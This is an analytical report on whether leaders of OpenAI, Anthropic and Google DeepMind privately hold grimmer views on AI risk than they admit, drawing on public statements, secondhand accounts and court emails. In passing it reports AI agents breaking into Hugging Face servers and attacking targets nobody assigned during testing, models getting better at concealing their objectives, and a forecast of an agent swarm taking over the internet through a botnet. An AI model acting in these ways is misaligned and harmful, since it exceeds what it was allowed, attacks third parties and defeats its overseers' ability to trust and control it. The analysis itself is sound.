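# Do AI lab leaders privately hold darker views on AI risk than they admit publicly?

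## What the leaders of AI companies have said in public about the danger

Campaigners, scientists and former employees say that the heads of the leading AI companies sound more frightened, or more resigned, in private than in public. The claim is mainly about three people: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research executive who co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Their companies are frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models. All three are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field.

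"Darker" is vague and could refer to four different beliefs. A leader may privately assign a higher probability to AI causing catastrophe (known in the field as p(doom)). They may expect dangerous systems sooner than they tell newspapers. They may have given up on restraint, believing that nobody can leave the race and that dropping out would only give the lead to someone worse. Or they may be indifferent because they hold the successor view, that replacing humans with digital minds would be acceptable or even good. Such a leader could be happy about an outcome that most people would consider the end of the world. A leader can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone who puts the risk at 50 percent may still be campaigning for a treaty.

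A public-private gap exists only where the same person says one thing in public and says or believes another in private at about the same time. People change their minds, and the evidence in this field changes too. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, but that it makes sense now. A worried private remark from 2026 would differ from a calm public one from 2023, but it would be wrong to call that difference concealment. The two statements must also be about the same outcome, because extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans, is only part of what people mean when they say that AI may go badly.

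### Altman

Altman's most alarming statement is also one of the oldest. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published some months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He added that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to destroy every human. He was therefore ranking dangers by their worst case, and he gave no probability or date. The same year, he made a much-quoted quip that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This is even weaker evidence, since Shin (2023), writing in *Fortune*, took it to be at least partly a joke.

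The "lights out" remark comes from an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said that the bad case "is like lights out for all of us", and that it was important to say so. Here too, he didn't say how likely the worst case was. He also said that the clear danger was accidental misuse, not an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil", and that there should be much more safety work.

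In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and Amodei, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Hassabis signed too. Signing commits each of them to the view that the risk is large enough to deserve governments' attention, but not to a particular probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50 percent.

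That same month Altman publicly expressed the kind of resignation about superintelligence that critics tend to describe as a private confession. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on OpenAI's website, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence from being built. They argued that the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is growing, and a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work anyway.

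Altman's tone then softened while his predicted dates for superintelligence drew closer. In September 2024 he wrote that it might arrive in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took this as a sign that it could come sooner than many people expect. If "a few" means two or three, that is between five and a half and eight years. By June 2025 Altman was saying that humanity was "close" to it. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Superintelligence Predictions Include ‘Whole Classes of Jobs’*, summarised a blog post that was largely about disappearing jobs, cheaper AI and robots that build the infrastructure for more AI. If Altman's private fears ever went far beyond what he said in public, it was most likely during these two years, when his public statements were mildest.

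The statements stopped being mild in September 2026. That July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during internal testing. On September 11 Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs, a story Slashdot relayed in *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Altman replied publicly to Amodei's new essay. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a primary topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks (reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026).

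This is one of the few cases where Altman commented inside and outside the company a day apart, and the two statements agree. That may not mean much, because a chief executive who addresses the whole staff of a company like OpenAI expects the speech to reach the press, and this one leaked at once. The reply also implies a lag, since the leadership had been discussing a slowdown for some weeks before Altman endorsed one in public. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published similar doubts, so the lag between private discussion and public statement was short.

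On September 14 Altman named two ways in which AI could go very badly, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*: humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. Altman also wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be." In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that pacing would have drawbacks but would be worth it. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while holding it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give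 up human control in building it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, highlighted that line and the irony that Altman and Brockman were the ones writing it.

In these warnings Altman still gives no risk estimate, after eleven years of writing about the subject. He has also plainly denied the successor view in public: "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity, and AI must always serve people." The denial is weak evidence of what he believes, because a person who privately welcomed replacement would be unlikely to say so. But it does put a dated position on record, and a private remark from the same months that favoured replacement would directly contradict it.

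In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores complained that tech companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. If Bores is right, this is serious, but it isn't evidence of hidden fear, because on its face it suggests that the company is less worried than its leader sounds.

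### Amodei

Amodei is the only one of the three who has put numbers on the danger. On a podcast in October 2023, he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through misuse by people and states as well as failures of the models themselves. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He gave no time period for either estimate. Both cover outcomes broader than extinction, although journalists often present them as extinction risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), for example, gives the range as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

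Amodei has persistently rejected the word "doomer" while giving these numbers, and expressed anger at the label to the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from January, defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable, which Amodei considers both false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly as a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk. Someone can think the risk is large without being a doomer in this sense. Amodei writes in the same essay that humanity is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", and that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. Amodei prefers this term for systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. Rejecting the label is therefore compatible with the 25 percent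 estimate, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a public denial that a private estimate could contradict.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Two things had convinced Amodei that the industry must improve its models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. In a forecast that made headlines, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm like that might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

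Headlines tended to drop the forecast's conditions. It describes what a swarm *could* do if it had greater capabilities and was about as misaligned as the one in July, and it predicts vast economic damage, not extinction. It therefore can't simply be added to the 25 percent or read as an update of that figure. Unlike Amodei's earlier published numbers, it ties a specific disaster to the following year. The proposed remedy had three steps: outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once; coordination among companies in democratic countries; and coordination between governments worldwide.

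In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) seems to retreat from numbers altogether. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on what people do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small." He has not necessarily withdrawn the 25 percent figure he gave in 2025. To use invented numbers, if good choices would bring the risk down to 2 percent and bad ones would leave it at 50, someone who thought good choices 52 percent likely would put the overall risk at about 25 percent, and could also say that the risk could be very small. Still, the change of emphasis is convenient for a company that is about to sell shares, and someone who reads only the November essay will come away calmer than someone who heard the 2025 figure.

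Amodei has also said publicly that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) considers this position too hopeful and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China.

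Actions are usually better evidence of belief than essays are, and Amodei announced some. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay could grow. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would set back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Steps of that size fit a moderately worried leader as well as a very frightened one who thinks rivals would take the lead if Anthropic did more, so they don't help much in telling the two apart.

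### Hassabis

There is less on record from Hassabis. He signed the May 2023 statement, and on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 he called the risk "non-zero" but declined to estimate it, saying that a figure would suggest a precision nobody has. He calls himself a "cautious optimist". He sounded more urgent in July 2026, when, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, he asked for safeguards in the "precious window before AGI arrives".

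These statements are not exactly reassuring, but they are very hard to contradict. A "non-zero" risk could be 1 percent or 60 percent, so almost any private remark by Hassabis would be consistent with it unless he had called the danger imaginary.

### A warning under legal liability

In October 2026 Anthropic made public its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares in the United States. The company is legally liable if the document misleads investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta.

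Alongside the usual warnings about competition and key staff, Anthropic's SEC filing contains the widely quoted phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed the full sentence, which is more careful. It says concerns have been "raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers and officials that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic told investors that some people are worried, but not that the company or Amodei thinks such a catastrophe is likely. Nolan notes more concrete warnings that the models have become better at concealing their objectives and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

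The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the headlines. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he argues that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it wants a grand mission but also wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He observes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats keeping models aligned as a mostly prosaic problem.

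Both readings describe the text fairly, but neither is good evidence of what Amodei believes. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If Amodei privately put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent, the lawyers would have written that sentence, because leaving out a known risk invites lawsuits and including one does little harm. If his private figure were 5 percent, they would still have written it, because he and several employees had already said as much in public and an omission would look deceitful. The soft wording is no more informative, since bankers who want to sell shares would prefer it whatever the chief executive feared. The ratio is therefore close to one for both the sentence and its soft wording. The filing supports only a smaller conclusion, that Anthropic addressed investors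 in milder terms than Amodei had used for the general public six weeks earlier, and anyone could read both documents.

### How much room the public record leaves

Resignation to the race is the easiest of the four beliefs to deal with, because Altman and Amodei have both argued in print that nobody can simply stop. In September, the week the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Axios described executives who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments to do it. A reported private remark by one of these leaders that somebody else would build the technology anyway would therefore reveal something new only if it came before the published statements or went well beyond them.

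How much a leader could be hiding about the risk depends largely on the estimate they have already given in public. A leader who says 1 percent and believes 25 percent has understated the odds of disaster by a factor of 33, because the odds are 1 to 99 in the first case and 1 to 3 in the second. Amodei's public estimate is 25 percent, so he would have to believe about 92 percent to be understating the odds by as much. That is not impossible, but he would then also be lying when he says AI can be built safely, and about much else in his essays. A private estimate of 40 percent is easier to imagine, and would hardly be a scandal.

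Altman and Hassabis have given no public figure to compare with a private estimate. Altman's tone has changed a great deal. In 2015 he spoke of the greatest threat to humanity, in 2025 of jobs and robots, and in 2026 of never building superintelligence at all. New evidence may explain the change, and there was plenty of it in the summer of 2026. A change of audience may also explain it, since a blogger with no product, a chief executive raising money and an industry leader facing regulation each have reasons to speak differently. His public statements alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A private statement could be, if Altman himself wrote or said it in 2024 or 2025, when he was quieter in public about the danger.

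## Secondhand reports of private conversations, and how much weight they bear

In late 2025, while Altman still sounded calm in public, two well-connected critics of the industry described much grimmer private conversations. One was Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. The other was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Both gave secondhand reports, meaning that the account comes from someone other than the leader who spoke, whether or not that person was in the room. Neither critic named the leaders he was describing.

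### Harris and the people who would light the fire

Harris told his best-known stories in November 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said that "there's a different conversation happening publicly than the one that's happening privately," and quoted a friend who had interviewed many people at the very top of the AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, many fell back on the claims that the outcome is determined, that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend said that they found it thrilling to start a fire and that, since they expected to die either way, "they prefer to light it and see what happens."

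The executives talked to the friend, who told Harris, who told the audience. The friend was also summarising many people, so nobody can tell whether any single executive made all three claims. Someone might think that AI is inevitable but hate the idea of being replaced by it. Part of the summary is also the friend's own interpretation, since few executives would describe themselves as having an "ego religious intuition" about becoming part of the new intelligence.

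Harris's other story is more specific. Someone asked a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies about a hypothetical 20 percent chance that everybody dies and 80 percent chance of utopia. The co-founder supposedly answered that he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia." It isn't clear whether Harris was there. He said he had heard it "from one of the co-founders", but he introduced the story by saying that he and Bartlett both know people who have had private conversations.

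If the story is true, it is damning evidence that this man would gamble with other people's lives. It is much weaker evidence of his risk estimate, because he was answering a hypothetical question. Even if he did believe the 20 percent figure, lab leaders have given figures at least that high in public. Amodei had given a higher one two months earlier, and Harris himself remarked that Elon Musk had used the same number in an interview.

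Bartlett replied that the story was "almost verbatim" what a very successful friend had told him about a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". This may be confirmation, or both stories could come from the same conversation. In that case, they would strengthen the evidence that it took place, but they would still be about one man. Bartlett also spoke second, and hearing one version of a story tends to reshape the memory of another. He says he usually gets such stories "one step removed", from people he trusts who have met the leaders.

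Bartlett also cited a billionaire friend who thinks nobody should build AI if there is even a 5 percent chance of disaster. According to this friend, some of the people who run the companies privately believe the chance is "much higher than that". Amodei's public estimate is also much higher than 5 percent, so the private belief the friend describes is not necessarily darker than what lab leaders say publicly.

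In the spring of 2026, Harris moved from reporting what leaders had said to describing their psychology. He told the podcaster Chris Williamson that there is "kind of a death wish" at the top of the tech industry, meaning that leaders who think nobody can stop the technology are willing to take the risk (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). A week later, he said on Sam Harris's podcast (the two are not related) that leaders "subconsciously have pre-accepted" the end of the world, according to another transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Leaders can't have confided a subconscious belief to him, so these remarks are Harris's interpretation and shouldn't count as further testimony.

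Harris also retells public remarks, which gives some idea of how he might handle private ones. In November he quoted Musk as saying on Joe Rogan's podcast that he would prefer to be there when it all happens. In April Harris gave a similar line in different words and thought it came from the Cannes Film Festival "or something in France", though Musk may have said it twice.

A second example is more worrying. Harris told Sam Harris that the investor Peter Thiel, when a *New York Times* columnist asked him whether the human species should endure, "stutters for 17 seconds", but did not mention Thiel's answer. In the clip, which Harris had already discussed with Williamson, Thiel hesitates for a long time, then says yes and adds that he would also like to solve humanity's problems radically. Harris seems to preserve the general drift of a remark but lose qualifications that would soften it, and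 the same may be true of his accounts of private conversations.

### Russell's unnamed chief executive

Russell's account passed through fewer people, because he says he heard the remark himself. "I talked to one of the CEOs — I won't say which one," he told Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, a newspaper interview from late 2025. By Russell's account, the CEO saw the companies as caught in an arms race that none of them could leave on its own. The CEO thought only governments could stop it, through effective regulation, and didn't expect them to do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster."

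It matters a great deal whether the man was predicting the effect of such a disaster or hoping for one. Predicting that governments will act only after a catastrophe is gloomy about politics, but plenty of people who think AI is fairly safe would agree with it. Calling the catastrophe the best realistic outcome is much darker, because it implies that a future where governments do nothing and everything turns out fine is unlikely.

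Russell attributes both thoughts to the same chief executive. In Whitworth's interview, Russell says the executive thinks something on the scale of Chernobyl is "the best we can hope for". In February 2026, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said that one chief executive had called such a disaster the best case because it "would get governments to regulate." Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, published after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, gives the fullest reasoning. Russell explained that if governments stay out, "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" comes later, so the smaller disaster is better.

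Russell's story has therefore stayed consistent for more than half a year. That counts in his favour, though people who retell a story often remember their last telling rather than the event. The remark may also be less extreme than it sounds. A leader could share Amodei's public view that good choices would make the risk very small, and still doubt that governments will make those choices without a shock. Such a leader would be more pessimistic about politics than about the technology, but his overall risk estimate would still be high.

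Russell's interviews contain some clues to who made the Chernobyl remark. He told Whitworth that he had not talked to Musk "for years", which makes Musk unlikely. On NDTV he named Amodei as the one leader who had spoken openly, then said he had heard similar things in private from "the other CEOs", one of whom made the remark. Taken literally, that rules out Amodei. It leaves Altman, Hassabis and the heads of several other large companies, and it would be unfair to attribute the remark to any of them. Because Russell names nobody, every chief executive can stay silent, and a denial from one would only lead people to guess again.

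His broader claims are less consistent. On NDTV he said that nearly all the leading chief executives have admitted "enormous risk to humanity" and will say in private, "I wish I could stop". In another interview in New Delhi that month, he was more careful. "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm," he said, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. With "I believe", he presented this as his inference rather than something the CEOs had told him. AFP conducted that interview, and Courthouse News also ran its story, as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. The reports in all three outlets therefore rest on what one professor said during a visit to New Delhi.

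The meaning of "enormous risk" also depends on who is speaking. Russell told Whitworth that an acceptable chance of extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By that standard, a leader who privately admitted to a 1 percent chance would be describing a risk at least a million times too high. Whitworth also lists public estimates far above 1 percent, including 10 percent from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

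Russell's statement that only Amodei has publicly wished he could stop fits the public record poorly. In his essays from the autumn of 2026, Amodei argues for slowing down but against stopping. Russell may have been condensing something Amodei said earlier, but if he turned "slow down" into "stop" when reporting a public remark, he may have done the same with the private ones. If Russell meant slowing down, Amodei is no longer alone, since Altman endorsed pacing in September.

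That endorsement also gives Russell's account some support. In late 2025 he reported that a chief executive privately thought no company could leave the race and wanted governments to end it. Less than a year later, Altman and Amodei were both publicly asking for something close to that. We would expect this if Russell had described the leaders' mood accurately, though the summer's evidence may simply have changed their minds.

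### Larry Page and the successor view

Harris's friend also attributed the successor view to executives. The most famous private remark in its favour is attributed to a named person, Larry Page, who co-founded Google and was running it when it bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Musk, Page called him a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of digital minds.

The physicist Max Tegmark also describes the argument between Musk and Page, including Page's use of the word, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while the *New York Times*, also in 2023, placed it at his 2015 party. The two men were friends and may well have had the argument more than once. Musk has an obvious interest in the story, because he presents it as a reason for founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. But since Tegmark also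 reports it, it is reasonable to believe that Page said something like this. Still, it is one man's remark in a heated argument at least a decade ago, and Page is not one of the three leaders.

A leader who holds a successor view has different values, but doesn't necessarily think the risk is higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that two leaders both think there is a 30 percent chance that digital minds will replace humanity. The one who would hate this reports a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, while the one who would welcome it may sincerely report a risk close to zero. A leader with this view could therefore sound calmer than his colleagues in public and in private, and asking for his p(doom) wouldn't reveal the difference unless he was also asked what he counts as doom.

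There is some evidence that people in the industry are unsure whether it would be bad if machines destroyed everyone and took over. Sam Harris said on his podcast that "you literally meet people who are agnostic" about this, but he named nobody and didn't say that they run AI companies. Altman has publicly denied holding the view, and the reports from Harris and his friend are too vague to contradict him.

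### How far a report should change someone's mind

A secondhand report deserves more weight if the teller heard the remark directly, names the speaker, gives checkable details and tells the story the same way each time. It deserves less if the teller benefits from the story, if they picked it because it was the most alarming thing they had heard, or if it comes from the same circle as reports already counted.

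Russell's account does well on directness and fairly well on consistency, but he gives no name. Harris's fire story has neither a name nor a direct witness, and his story about the co-founder includes a detail, the 80/20 bet, that nobody can check without knowing who made it. Both men also have an interest in the stories they tell. Russell is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the moral of his story is that governments must regulate. By April 2026 Harris was promoting a documentary about AI he had helped bring about. These interests don't make them dishonest, but they do make them more likely to remember and repeat remarks that suit their cause.

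The likelihood ratio can be used to estimate roughly how much a report like Russell's should change someone's belief that a public-private gap exists. It is the probability of such a report if there is a gap, divided by the probability if there is not. Multiplying the odds of a gap before hearing the report by this ratio gives the odds afterward. If, to use invented figures, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2. Someone who started at even odds would then move to 2 to 1, which raises the probability of a gap from 50 to 67 percent.

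A second report that was independent and just as good would double the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But a report from the same circle may partly echo the first, so it might multiply the odds by only 1.2, to 2.4 to 1, or 71 percent. The circle here is small. Harris cites Russell's estimates, and in April he described humanity's choice as either "a Chernobyl" that forces a clampdown or enough foresight to act before one. This is close to the reasoning that Russell had been attributing to the chief executive since 2025. Harris may have reached it by himself, but it would be rash to assume that the two men don't know each other's stories.

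Selection weakens the evidence further, because the public hears only about the alarming remarks. A leader might have 100 private conversations about AI in a year. If he hides nothing, each might still have a 1 percent chance of producing an alarming remark, because he is tired, joking, or agreeing with a frightened guest. If he hides darker views, the chance might be 5 percent. An alarming remark overheard in a randomly chosen conversation would then have a ratio of 5. But the chance of at least one such remark in 100 conversations is 63 percent if he hides nothing and 99 percent if he hides darker views, so a report that he once made one has a ratio of only about 1.6. These figures are also invented, but the effect is real, and it grows with the number of people who talk to leaders and then go on podcasts.

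The ratio also depends on which dark belief is being tested. Russell's story hardly changes the odds that leaders feel unable to leave the race, because Altman had already published much the same view in 2023. It is stronger evidence about a leader's confidence that governments will act in time. At least one leader seems to have been gloomier about that than the leaders' public statements of 2025 suggest.

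There is still a good case for taking these reports seriously. Harris and Russell do know people in the industry. Harris says that people inside the AI labs phoned him in January 2023 to warn of a huge jump in capabilities and an out-of-control arms race. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Harris and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, later interviewed about 100 leading people in AI. Russell has worked in the field for more than 40 years, and it would be strange if chief executives never spoke frankly to him. He also has an innocent reason for withholding the name, since nobody would confide in him again if he gave it.

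Leaders also have reasons to keep quiet. Russell told Whitworth that investors won't tolerate "anyone who has second thoughts" and that a chief executive who tried to slow down would be replaced. If he is right, leaders would voice their fears mainly in private, and their calm public statements would be poor evidence of what they believe. But he may be overstating the risk of speaking openly, since Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate at a public event in 2025 and kept his job and his investors.

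People can tailor their private remarks to the listener, too. A chief executive who tells a famous critic "I wish I could stop" risks very little, gains some sympathy, and shifts the blame from himself to the AI race. He may also mean it, but he might sound quite different in private with an investor an hour later.

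## Emails, diaries and court exhibits, and the charge that leaders exaggerate the danger

Private papers don't depend on anyone's memory, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk has made many of them public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. Before the trial, each side had to give the other its relevant papers, and the lawyers filed emails, text messages and parts of Brockman's diary as evidence. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore never decided whether the papers prove deceit.

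A dated message to a colleague is better evidence than a recollection years later, because its wording is fixed and the writer didn't yet know how things would turn out. But lawyers chose these messages to win a case about money and promises, so they aren't a fair sample of what the founders thought about. The founders also had something to gain from each other when they wrote them, because Altman wanted Musk's money and Musk wanted control. Most of the documents date from 2015 to 2018, so few cover 2024 and 2025, when Altman sounded calmest in public.

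### Altman's pitch to Musk

Altman emailed Musk on May 25, 2015, a few months after writing his blog post about the greatest threat to humanity. He said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, and promised to support all regulation.

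The email shows that Altman was resigned to the race eight years before he published a similar view. His belief was hardly a secret, though. In his public posts that year, which *[Linkpost] Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints, he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to assume that such machines would never come or were definitely very far off, and he argued for regulation. The email adds his plan to build one.

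A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from court cases, lists it under the line "The mission would be to create the first general AI". Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also advised holding back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a note saying that the new project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He had been calling for regulation for months, so the note would have been a little contrived. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that in November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

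Altman was therefore about as worried in private in 2015 as he was in public. Musk was already famous for his fear of AI, so anyone asking for his money had a reason to sound worried too. That can't fully explain Altman's concern, since he had published the blog posts before making the pitch.

### Hassabis, DeepMind and the fear of a dictator

In one of the most revealing emails, Hassabis told Musk on January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, that open-sourcing AI (giving away the research and code) would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might "increase the risk to the world". An earlier release of the email blacked out his name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) printed it.

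Hassabis had publicly signed an open letter in January 2015 calling for research on making AI safe, and said soon afterwards that there were risks but that the technology to worry about was decades away. His email contains no date or probability that contradicts this. The email also served the interests of DeepMind, which had little to gain from a well-funded rival giving its work away. But he sent it to only one man and asked for his counterarguments, which people don't usually do when they are lobbying.

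Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that openness could be dangerous in a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump to superhuman AI, because it might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI but should share everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

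This is a real gap between what the founders said in public and in private, since they had just launched OpenAI with a promise of openness. They didn't hide the safety reason for long, and by March 2016 Brockman was preparing to tell *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The recruitment reason stayed private until OpenAI published Sutskever's email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk.

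Most of the fear in the founders' emails is about who would control AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that DeepMind's Hassabis could create one, but worried that Musk could too. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

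These are a rival's fears and poor evidence about Hassabis. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to him, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish" in a statement quoted by The Decoder (2024). OpenAI's founders didn't accuse Hassabis by name in public, but they did publish their general worry. In the company's charter of April 2018, they promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman named the same danger again in September 2026.

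Brockman came closest to discussing extinction in a long email to Musk on January 31, 2018. He wanted more effort on safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race. OpenAI's charter, published about ten weeks later, contains a similar warning about a race that leaves no time for safety. But Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The email shows optimism rather than hidden despair, although Brockman was trying to keep Musk as a donor.

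### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal was private, so it ought to be the most candid of the papers. Its best-known line is about money: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters, which covered Brockman's testimony, dates the entry to August 2017, but Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, dates it to September. Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, testified that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

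Brockman's entries on Musk are harsher. In November 2017 he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", in a passage included in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He expected Musk to say, correctly, that the others had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman had called the commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", but the entry is conditional. He wrote that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

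Brockman and others gave Musk a different impression. That September, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Brockman emailed Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit, less than three months after writing that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". OpenAI says the two men preferred a for-profit but were open to staying a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. Even so, Brockman was more guarded in his emails than in his diary. The founders' emails about risk may have been guarded too, since they were also written for other people to read.

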